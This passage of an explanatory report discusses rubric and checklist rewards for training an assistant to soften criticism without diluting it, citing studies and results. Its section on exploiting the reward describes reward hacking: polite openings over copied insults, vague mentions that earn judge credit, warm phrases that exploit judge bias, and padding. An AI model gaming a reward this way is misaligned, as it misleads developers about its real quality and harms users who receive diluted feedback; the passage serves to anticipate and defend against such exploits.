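Yes-or-no questions about each objection help a judge measure dilution, and the answers can also serve as a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the general method, which gives each request its own weighted list of criteria, called a rubric. A math problem with one correct answer needs a rubric with only one criterion.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested this approach on Qwen2.5 7B. A larger model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests and scored answers item by item, with help from short programs for items that code could check exactly. The researchers then trained the small model to prefer the higher-scoring answers. This was the only method they tried that improved results on all five benchmarks.

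One of those benchmarks, FollowBench, separates instructions about style from instructions about content:

| Training | Style instructions followed | Content instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 87.3% | 60.0% |
| Reward model Skywork | 88.0% | 52.8% |
| Reward model ArmoRM | 89.3% | 58.4% |
| Checklists | 90.7% | 66.4% |

Both general reward models made the small model slightly better at style and worse at content. This is consistent with preference training rewarding dilution, although the benchmark is small and its instructions were for answering questions. Skywork produced the best results on one test of general chat, so a checklist should supplement a general reward model, not replace it.

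Grading with checklists took about four days on eight high-end processors, while the training itself took about three hours. Averaging five scores per checklist item instead of 25 cut the grading time by more than half, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent, especially for content instructions.

### How a model could exploit the reward

Training makes a model better at earning its reward, which it can do without improving its rewrites. This is called *reward hacking*. None of the exploits below comes from an experiment on softened criticism, but researchers have seen exploits similar to several of them.

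#### A kind opening on top of the original

The model could write "Thanks so much for all your work!" and then copy the board note, including the insult. This would keep all of the criticism, and a judge that scored mainly on the opening might rate the tone highly.

The reward should require that the insult be gone and score tone sentence by sentence, with the harshest sentence capping the overall tone score. It should not penalize copying, because the chart sentence should stay as it is. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) uses a similarity reward that protects meaning without pushing the model toward a near copy.

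#### Objections without their force

The model could also mention every topic and criticize nothing, as in "I have some thoughts on the figure, the chart and the costs." Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that judges often give credit for such answers. They trained models on medical and scientific questions and sorted about 53,000 cases in which the training judge had accepted something that three stronger models all rejected:

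| Judge's error | Share of cases | What the error could look like for the board note |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | "The figure is meaningless" passes without its reason |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "Let's redo the figure before Friday" passes as a refusal to send the report |
| Accepting something only loosely related | 29.4% | "I have some thoughts on the chart" passes as an objection to it |

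When GPT-4o mini judged medical answers during training, stronger models rejected a growing share of the criteria it newly credited, from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge therefore greatly reduces undeserved credit but doesn't eliminate it.

The developer can split "The figure is meaningless because it leaves out every customer who cancelled" into separate questions about the verdict, the reason and the word "every". The judge should also have to quote the sentence that meets each criterion. *OPD Before RL* (2026) uses this rule against answers that only claim to meet the criteria. A softening model could learn the same trick by adding "All the original conditions still apply" without mentioning Friday.

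#### Warm phrases that please the judge

If a judge rewards a certain kind of phrase, the model may learn to produce it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a judge biases, such as a bonus for good wishes or for self-praise. In six of eight settings, a small model learned to exploit the bias. When they trained it on health questions without an added bias, its score on a medical benchmark rose from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for good wishes, it rose only to 43.2.

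The model learned a judge's bias sooner when the feature the judge favored often appeared in answers that were good anyway. This is a concern when training a model to soften criticism, because many good rewrites contain warm phrases. If a judge overvalues those phrases, the model might learn that quickly.

#### Padding

A model can satisfy every criterion in a rubric and still bury the main point in a long, friendly message. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with the stronger judge, evaluators using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including things, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

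A reward for softening needs criteria for what must not appear, such as invented praise, excuses and new hedges. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by 0 if an answer breaks any of its rules against exploits. Such vetoes are only as reliable as the judge that applies them. If a judge checks four rules and wrongly reports a violation of each 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 19% of perfect rewrites will get no reward (1 − 0.95⁴). The rules that trigger a veto should therefore be few and easy to check.

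*Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. This raised a stronger judge's scores on new test questions by up to 7%. The method suits criteria about tone better than criteria that check for specific objections, because a rewrite that left out the objection about the chart could pass whenever that criterion was hidden.

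Developers also need a second judge that plays no part in training. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the stronger judges' scores had peaked, so a developer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to stop.

### Cheaper alternatives to training

Developers can prompt the model to follow the six steps for softening a criticism, which takes almost no effort. Prompts strongly shifted the models' goals in Murthy and colleagues' study, so this is worth trying before any training. But prompts alone are unreliable, as van Nuenen showed by testing a request to preserve the author's voice.

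A second model can check each draft for dilution that the prompt failed to prevent. It compares the draft with a list of the original's objections and demands, and sends it back if any are missing or weaker. As an invented example, suppose a prompted assistant dilutes 10 of every 100 notes, and the checker catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the 90 good ones. Only 2 diluted notes then reach users, but all 100 have to be checked and 12 or 13 repaired. A weak checker could make the same errors as a weak training judge.

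If the assistant shows its changes, the critic can decide which to keep. *R^3* (2026), a system that rewrites advertisements to comply with rules, returns a list of edits, each tied to exact words in the source, and training rewards it for making few of them. For the board note, a similar list could begin with "Deleted: 'Did you even look at this data?'" and the manager could reject any edit with a click. But people seldom correct AI drafts, so this works best for a few important changes.

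These methods can also provide examples for training. When the checker catches a diluted draft, the original, the diluted draft and the repaired version form a triple once somebody has confirmed the repair and matched the politeness. A developer whose checker keeps catching the same mistake has a reason to train the model and some of the data to do it.
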